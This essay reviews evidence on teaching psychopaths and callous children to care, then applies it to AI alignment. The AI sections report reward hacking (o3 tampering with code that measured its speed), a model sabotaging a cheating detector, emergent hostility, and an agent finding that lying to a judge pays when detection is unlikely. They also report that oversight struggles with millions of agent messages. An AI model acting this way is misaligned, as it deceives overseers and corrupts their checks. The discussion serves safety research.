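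Staff also put psychopaths in seclusion or sent them for disciplinary treatment more often than other patients, and men who were punished in these ways more often were more likely to reoffend. According to Skeem and colleagues, nobody seems to have checked whether the programme's apparent effect would remain after accounting for this difference in punishment.

Matching also can't rule out other differences between men in a hospital and men in prison, but these would have to make the treated psychopaths look worse and the other treated men look better, so they don't easily explain the whole pattern. The study is fairly good evidence that this programme harmed psychopaths, but weak evidence that learning about feelings caused the harm. Rice and colleagues noted that the programme was unsuitable for psychopaths.

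### Other treatments for adults

Hare and colleagues reported a similar result in 2000 from a study of 278 men in seven English prisons. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict whether short courses in anger management and social skills would work. But among men who scored high on manipulative and callous traits, 86% of those who took the courses reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of those who didn't.

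Hare and colleagues suggested that such men learn to exploit people better. But they found a similar pattern for the prisons' educational and vocational courses, which are much less likely to teach manipulation. The prisons also didn't assign men to courses at random, so the men who took them may have differed from the start.

Skeem and colleagues' own study was more encouraging. They followed 871 psychiatric patients living in the community, including 72 they classed as psychopathic. With enough outpatient treatment, psychopathic patients seemed to become less violent to about the same degree as other patients. The researchers adjusted for differences in who got treatment, but couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured. Ordinary outpatient treatment is mostly medication and short-term therapy, which could make someone less violent without making them care more.

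A 2002 review by Randall Salekin of 44 studies put the average success rate at 62% for all treatments, 25% for therapeutic communities and 20% for control groups. But some of the studies defined psychopathy loosely enough to include juvenile delinquency, and the studies measured success differently. *Treatment of Psychopathic Offenders* (Olver, 2016) reports that Harris and Rice, two of the Penetanguishene researchers, still wrote in 2006 that no effective treatment existed.

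### Whether empathy lessons teach faking

Byrnes claims in *Foom & Doom 2* that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others accidentally teach them to fake empathy better. The source is Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* (2011), which says that talks about empathy were "like an empathy-faking finishing school" for one man. The psychiatrist Peter Tyrer (2012), reviewing the book, calls Ronson "quite a good journalist, with a nose for a story".

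The quoted line is a journalist's interpretation of a single case. It may be correct, but we can't infer from it how often this happens, or whether the man would have faked empathy just as well without the talks.

For a time, statistical evidence pointed the same way. In 1999, Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree reported on 283 imprisoned sex offenders who had been through group treatment. Those with high psychopathy scores who behaved well in treatment were almost four times as likely as the others to commit another serious offence. Seto and Barbaree suggested that these men were good at manipulating both therapists and victims.

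*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) re-examined the same offenders using more complete police records. Behaviour in treatment no longer predicted reoffending, whether or not the men had high psychopathy scores. Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, found some evidence for the opposite of the original finding. Among men with high scores, those who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out men who hadn't finished treatment.

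Empathy lessons might still teach offenders to fake empathy. Theory-of-mind training taught ordinary three-year-olds to lie for sweets. Researchers could test this directly by filming offenders talking about their victims before and after the lessons, then asking people who don't know which film is which to judge how sincere the offenders seem. If the offenders seemed more sincere after the lessons but treated people no better when they thought nobody would find out, that would support Byrnes's view.

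Byrnes accepts that some interventions reduce harm by appealing to psychopaths' interest in staying out of prison. He thinks these men are "still awful to the people around them", but at least they aren't murdering anyone. Reoffending rates don't show whether a man has begun to care or only wants to avoid prison.

### Teaching children to read emotions

Trials with children usually measure callous-unemotional traits as well as behaviour. In 2012, Mark Dadds and colleagues tested emotion-recognition training with 195 children aged 6 to 16 who had emotional and behavioural problems. Some families got ordinary parent training, and others also got exercises that parents and children practised together. *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) reports that children with high callous-unemotional traits improved more in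 both empathy and conduct with the extra exercises than with parent training alone.

Children who were taught what others feel behaved better, but neither improvements in recognising emotions nor improvements in affective empathy explained the change. The tests may have missed some of what the children learned. Or the exercises may have helped because a parent and child who had been fighting for years now spent time every day doing something together.

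Some of these children may also know what a frightened face looks like but not look at its eyes. In an earlier study by Dadds and colleagues, telling children with these traits to look at the eyes, without teaching them what fear is, temporarily brought their recognition of fear up to normal. This resembles Meffert's finding that psychopathic offenders' brain responses became more typical when she asked them to empathise.

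A more recent trial, *Impact VR* (2025), tested a virtual-reality programme on 110 young people aged 10 to 17 with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Half did four 25-minute sessions in which they identified emotions, practised calming down and chose kind responses to conflicts. The others watched a 25-minute slideshow on recognising emotions. Caregivers later rated the virtual-reality group 7.5 points lower on callous-unemotional traits, on a scale from 0 to 72, and also reported fewer conduct problems. The young people's own ratings of their traits didn't differ between the groups right after the programme, but three months later they were 6.5 points lower in the virtual-reality group.

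Both groups learned which features of a face show fear or sadness, so basic knowledge of expressions probably doesn't explain the difference. But the virtual-reality group had four times as much training, with feedback and points for correct answers, and practised things the slideshow didn't cover. The trial can't show which of these mattered.

Answers to the questionnaire could again be faked. One item is "I am concerned about the feelings of others", and a programme that rewards kind answers might teach young people how to answer it. Caregivers are harder to fool, but they may have known which programme the child had done. The trial also found no clear effect on *proactive* aggression, such as using force to get money. Concern for a victim should reduce this kind of aggression, but the result is weak evidence because the young people reported so little of it at the start.

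### Warmth and rewards

Children with callous-unemotional traits often seem to mind punishment less than other children, so a time-out may not teach them much. But in one study, parents found rewards equally effective whatever the child's level of these traits. Several treatments therefore rely more on rewards and affection.

Fleming and colleagues randomly assigned 43 families with a child aged 3 to 7 to one of two versions of parent training. In the standard version, a therapist behind a one-way mirror coached parents through a headset, first to play with and praise the child, then to use time-outs consistently. In the adapted version, the therapist also coached parents to be warm and affectionate, the child could earn tokens for good behaviour, and there were seven additional sessions on recognising and responding to other people's distress.

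During treatment, both groups improved on average in conduct and callous-unemotional traits, with no clear difference between them. Over the next three months, conduct got somewhat worse in the standard group but not in the adapted group. This difference was statistically clear on only one measure, which reflects how much parents see the child's behaviour as a problem. The adapted training may therefore have changed the parents' tolerance more than it changed the child.

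Fleming and colleagues also counted how many children improved by more than measurement error could explain. Three months after treatment, the figures for children who had completed it were:

| Reliable improvement in | Standard training | Adapted training |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conduct problems | 71% | 88% |
| Callous-unemotional traits | 27% | 29% |
| Affective empathy | 19% | 7% |

Most of the children behaved better, but far fewer became clearly less callous. The sessions on other people's distress don't seem to have made the children share others' feelings more. However, the adapted group started with higher empathy, and the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about the difference.

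Larger bodies of evidence show a similar gap between conduct and traits. A 2023 meta-analysis by Samantha Perlstein and colleagues combined 60 studies of 9,405 young people. Disruptive behaviour fell by 1.08 standard deviations in children with callous-unemotional traits and by 1.01 in those without. But the children with the traits behaved worse at the start and still did at the end.

Treatment had almost no average effect on the callous traits themselves (0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.20), but treatments that worked with parents reduced them slightly (0.21). The reduction was larger in the better-quality studies (0.26), which makes it less likely that poor methods produced it. However, the meta-analysis included studies without control groups, and parents who have spent months on a treatment may be inclined to see their child as kinder.

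Callous children can therefore learn to behave better, even though their traits usually change little. Thøgersen, Bjørnebekk and colleagues similarly found that, among 407 adolescents in family therapy, those with more of these traits did about as well as the rest (*Callous-Unemotional Traits Do Not Predict Functional Family Therapy Outcomes*, 2021). The study had no untreated group for comparison.

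### Finding out which part worked

The successful treatments could have worked by giving children new knowledge, directing their attention to other people, changing what they gained by behaving well, or improving their relationship with a parent. A warmer relationship might strengthen a social drive that was weak but not absent. The adapted parent training changed most of these things at once, so even a clear success couldn't have told us which mattered. Separate comparisons could:

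| Possible cause | A trial that would test it |
|---|---|
| New knowledge | Teach children about feelings or about something else, with the same adult for the same number of hours |
| Attention | Remind some children to look at people's eyes, without teaching them what expressions mean |
| Incentives | Give rewards for kindness, then stop them and see what children do when they think nobody will find out |
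| Warmer relationship | Coach parents in affectionate play that never mentions feelings, and compare it with equal time on a neutral activity |

In 2019, Dadds and colleagues compared two additions to parent training for 40 children aged 3 to 8 who had conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits. One group added exercises in eye contact and emotional engagement, and the other added child-led play. The eye-contact exercises didn't improve conduct or callous-unemotional traits more than play did. This gives some reason to doubt that eye contact was the important ingredient, but a trial of 40 children could easily miss a modest benefit.

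Trials also need a measure that distinguishes concern for others from skill at working out what they need. Researchers could tell trained and untrained children exactly what another child needs, then let them secretly give up some of their own sweets to provide it. If the training had only improved that skill, both groups should give about the same amount, because both have been told what the child needs. If it had made the trained children care more, they should give more.

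Even if callous children came to care about others, the reason could be hard to identify. If affectionate play worked, the child may have been born with a weak liking for affection that the play strengthened, or may have come to value the parent because play and cuddles are pleasant. It would be more surprising if children who had earned only tokens for kindness kept making secret sacrifices for years after the tokens stopped. That would be evidence that concern can grow from ordinary rewards, but researchers still couldn't be sure that the children had started with no social drive.

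## Language models, reward-trained agents and human goals

People who use chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT mostly find them kind and helpful. Byrnes broadly agrees, but thinks this is weak evidence about more powerful AI in the future. His argument, in *Foom & Doom 2*, depends on the difference between learning to imitate people and learning from reward.

### Turning a prediction into an action

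Chatbots run on *large language models*. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, these models learn to predict text, most of it written by people. One document might say, "The child behind Ahmed was crying, so he let her go first."

1. The model takes in the words up to "he" and gives each possible next word a probability.
2. The training program looks up the word the author actually wrote, "let", and adjusts the model so that "let" becomes a little more probable there.
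3. When someone later uses the model to write, it again gives each possible word a probability. The program picks a word accordingly, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

If the model assigns "let" a probability of 0.7, it will write "let" about 70% of the time. It doesn't need a reward for letting children go first or a wish to imitate people who do. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

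A language model can directly output the words it predicts, but a person who predicts what someone else will say is predicting sounds, and to say the same thing she would have to move her tongue and larynx. Byrnes thinks people imitate each other only when something makes them want to. For example, you may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but you will probably lose interest if someone you despise does.

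A pretrained language model learns only what people wrote, and it comes to act as they do because its programmers chose to output its predictions. Outputting them plays the role that a wish to imitate would play in a person, so pretraining is not a counterexample to the motivational claim, though it might look like one. The programmers could have used the same model only to flag improbable sentences, and it would have learned just as much about Ahmed without writing anything.

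The people who wrote a language model's training text had ordinary social drives, and the model picks up patterns of behaviour that those drives produced. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes says this is why language models behave to some extent as if they wanted approval. He leaves open whether that behaviour will last as models get more powerful.

### An agent that learns from reward

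Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to overtake language models eventually. It would plan with a world model and learn from reward, as he thinks brains do, without imitating anyone. An example would be an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each ice cream and nothing for anything else.

1. It watches Ahmed, and its world model learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that the vendor refuses to serve people who push in.
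2. It considers several plans, such as queuing or shouting that the van is on fire, and estimates how much reward each would bring.
3. It carries out the plan with the highest estimate.
4. The reward function scores the result, and the agent adjusts its estimates.

What Ahmed wants matters to this agent only if it affects the chance of getting ice cream. Byrnes compares watching Ahmed to watching water run off a cliff, which doesn't make anyone want to jump off too.

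Programmers could add other people's welfare to the reward, as Yoshida and Man did in their simulations. But a capable agent may earn the reward in ways its programmers didn't intend. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of an agent that forcibly drugs a person because it gets a reward when they are happy. An agent penalized for lying may similarly learn only that "it's bad to get caught lying".

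Byrnes doesn't think rewarding good behaviour would fix this. He expects that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would want people to *notice* it doing so. But in his proposal about human social drives, the reward can depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what they do, so someone can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching.

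### Byrnes's forecast

In June 2025, Byrnes concluded that if a future AI of this kind seemed nice, we could be "all but certain" that it was pretending, unless someone had invented better methods by then. In February 2026, he extended the argument to any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). He claims that only imitation and *consequentialism* can make an AI good at difficult things. A consequentialist system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He thinks that imitation can't go far enough beyond what people already know, and that a superintelligence would therefore have to rely on consequentialism and would be ruthless by default.

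Byrnes's forecast is conditional. He thinks most humans avoid this outcome because they evolved social drives, and that programmers might build something similar into AI, but he says nobody yet knows how to write the reward function.

Today's models combine both methods. After pretraining, companies reward answers that people or other models rate highly. They then reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct number or a program that passes its tests. Byrnes sketches the effect in a diagram. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose 60% of a pretrained model's behaviour is reliably nice, 5% is nice but would turn into betrayal given the chance, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Training on ratings can remove most of the last group, but the first two earn the same ratings, so the ratio between them stays at 12 to 1. Rewards for results then favour whatever works, including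 cheating, and Byrnes expects this to make betrayal more common.

In 2025, he attributed 99% of models' abilities to pretraining. His example was a hard proof that an untrained model would produce with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with 0.1%, and a fully trained one with 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, slightly less than he claimed.

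However, the amount of information reward training adds is a poor measure of where a model's motives come from. In the earlier calculation about buying Ahmed an ice cream, the agent either helped him or knocked the ice cream out of his hand, depending on whether one weight was 3 or −3. Changing the weight's sign takes a single bit. Reward training could therefore add very little information and still determine whether a model treats people well.

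According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pretraining grew a millionfold in scale between GPT-1 and GPT-4 but has grown little since, and companies have turned to large amounts of reward training instead.

### Whether human motives could survive reward training

Byrnes treats imitation and consequentialism as alternatives, but one might build on the other. Victor Levoso, commenting on the February essay, suggests that a language model trained by reward might pursue goals effectively and still have human-like goals, because it started by imitating humans. People are consequentialists too, and most of them aren't ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might pick up both their ability to pursue goals and the limits they place on how they do it. (Levoso was putting the optimists' case, and expects that in practice developers would probably make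 such models ruthless by accident.)

Byrnes answers that the human part would be diluted. He imagines millions of AI systems sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, inventing one new science after another without human help. They would need some standard for deciding which ideas to keep. As they learned more, that standard would have more influence on them, and the human text they started from would have less.

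Another commenter replies that developers could keep training a model's character throughout this process. People also interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which can strengthen those values. This resembles shard theory's argument that values can protect themselves, and it has the same weakness, because a model can protect its values only from changes it detects. But Byrnes's argument also has a gap. If a model is rewarded for good physics and the new learning has nothing to do with kindness, even a lot of it may leave kindness unchanged. It would reduce kindness only if unkind methods earned more reward.

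Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raises the possibility that methods for aligning one kind of AI could transfer to the other. Self-other overlap training is one method that might, since it reduced deception both in language models and in a simple agent that learned from reward. But methods that rely on explaining something in words require a model that has learned from human language, so they would be harder to use on an agent that hasn't.

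### What a model knows about human values

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from language models. Earlier writers on AI safety had worried that nobody could specify what people value without leaving out something important. For example, a machine told only to get your mother out of a burning building might blow up the building and throw her clear. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. Developers can therefore ask a model about human values instead of writing them all down.

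A model can know what people value without caring about it, as a skilled bully knows what will hurt a classmate. In response to this objection, Barnett says he never claimed the model cared. Developers have to specify a goal and then make an AI pursue it, and he thinks language models have made specifying the goal much easier. People can examine a model's judgements and use them in training, even if the model doesn't care about what people value.

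This is a good answer, and it weakens one of Byrnes's arguments, that programmers have to write reward functions in code, which can't capture what they mean the way ordinary language does. The code can call a language model to score what the agent did.

The second task remains difficult, though. Suppose a language model judges an agent's reports. An honest report scores 1, a lie that fools the judge scores 2, and a lie that the judge catches scores −5. If the chance of getting caught is p, a lie scores 2(1 − p) − 5p, or 2 − 7p, on average, which is more than 1 whenever p is below 1/7. A better judge would leave fewer opportunities to gain by lying, but an agent that could recognise them would still take them, like the agent in the earlier example that stopped helping when it was unlikely to benefit. To make the agent honest on those occasions too, training would have to give it some motive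 besides a high score.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Results in mathematics have since put Byrnes's claim about the limits of imitation to a difficult test. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its AI system had solved a famous problem about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with complete computer-checkable proofs and that only 21% were counterexamples. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*.

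These models produced new ideas as well as recombining familiar steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) finds "clever new ideas" in the October papers and expects mathematicians to be able to use them elsewhere. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls AI systems superhuman at solving open problems. Byrnes's claim was wrong if it meant that language models couldn't outdo the best human mathematicians.

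However, these results don't settle whether a language model would pass his own test, the sealed box. In an interview with Liron Shapira in early 2026, he allowed that a language model might invent an important new concept in mathematics, but he doubted that it could then build on the concept for months if that concept existed only in the text it was working from and not in the model itself.

OpenAI's fluid-flow agents built on the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 of them had found in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff gave that solution to other agents and moved more agents onto the main problem. The staff also passed useful ideas between groups and replaced the model when a further-trained version became available. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. The agents went further than any human had, but people chose the problem and helped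 decide which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI doesn't describe how it trained the model, so it is hard to tell how much of this success came from reward training. When an earlier OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Alexander Wei of OpenAI, in a post quoted by Simon Willison, credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". Reinforcement learning means learning from reward, and test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Reward training probably contributed a great deal to the 2026 results too.

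Even so, the ideas in the proofs could have come largely from pretraining. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a pretrained model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It would complete the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts. If reward training raises the chance to 95% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time, even though it could already produce every step before that training. To measure what reward training adds, we would need to test the same model on the same problems before and after it.

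If imitation produced most of the results, it can go much further than Byrnes thought. If reward training did, language models are already becoming more like the systems he expects to be callous. That is a problem for anyone who finds current models reassuring and expects them to stay that way, and we should check whether the models are also starting to behave callously.

### Models that act against what they know users want

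In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some models cheated on programming tasks. For example, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program faster, it sometimes tampered with the code that measured speed. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on one set of research tasks, where it could usually see how METR would score it. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%).

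METR also asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, and it answered no all ten times. So o3 could state what users wanted and still act against it. This fits the view that knowing what others want isn't enough to motivate an agent to provide it. But it doesn't show that o3 intended to deceive anyone. Training may have rewarded similar tricks, which then became something like a habit.

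In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat has wider effects. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with rewards on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

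In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The rewards were the same in both versions, so they alone can't explain the difference. Presumably, the model had learned from human text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and permission to cheat weakened that association.

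This supports part of Levoso's suggestion, because what the model had learned by imitation still influenced it during reward training. But here the influence made the model worse. Human text describes liars and saboteurs as well as kind people.

Models can also start to misbehave without any reward training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The problem didn't appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

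These results complicate Byrnes's view that training by imitation is fairly safe and training by reward is dangerous. Imitating a narrow set of bad examples can make a model broadly hostile, and a change of wording can remove much of the harm that reward training does. However, his forecast is about systems in which reward has far more influence than it had in these experiments. The experiments therefore can't show whether permission to cheat, or anything else that relies on associations from human text, would help in those systems.

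### How well anyone can check

Reassuring behaviour is also weak evidence if a model might behave well only because it is being observed. Observing AI systems gets harder as they do more. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the fluid-flow problem. OpenAI says it monitored them, but a person reading one message every ten seconds would need more than 300 days without a break to read them all. Other models can read the messages, but then people have to trust those models too.

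Byrnes told Shapira that human oversight of much more powerful AI seemed far-fetched, because too many systems would be thinking too fast and they might be hiding their intentions. A callous model that isn't capable enough to do serious harm may be safe to use even if nobody can tell it is callous. But if models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, they will become less safe as they become more capable.
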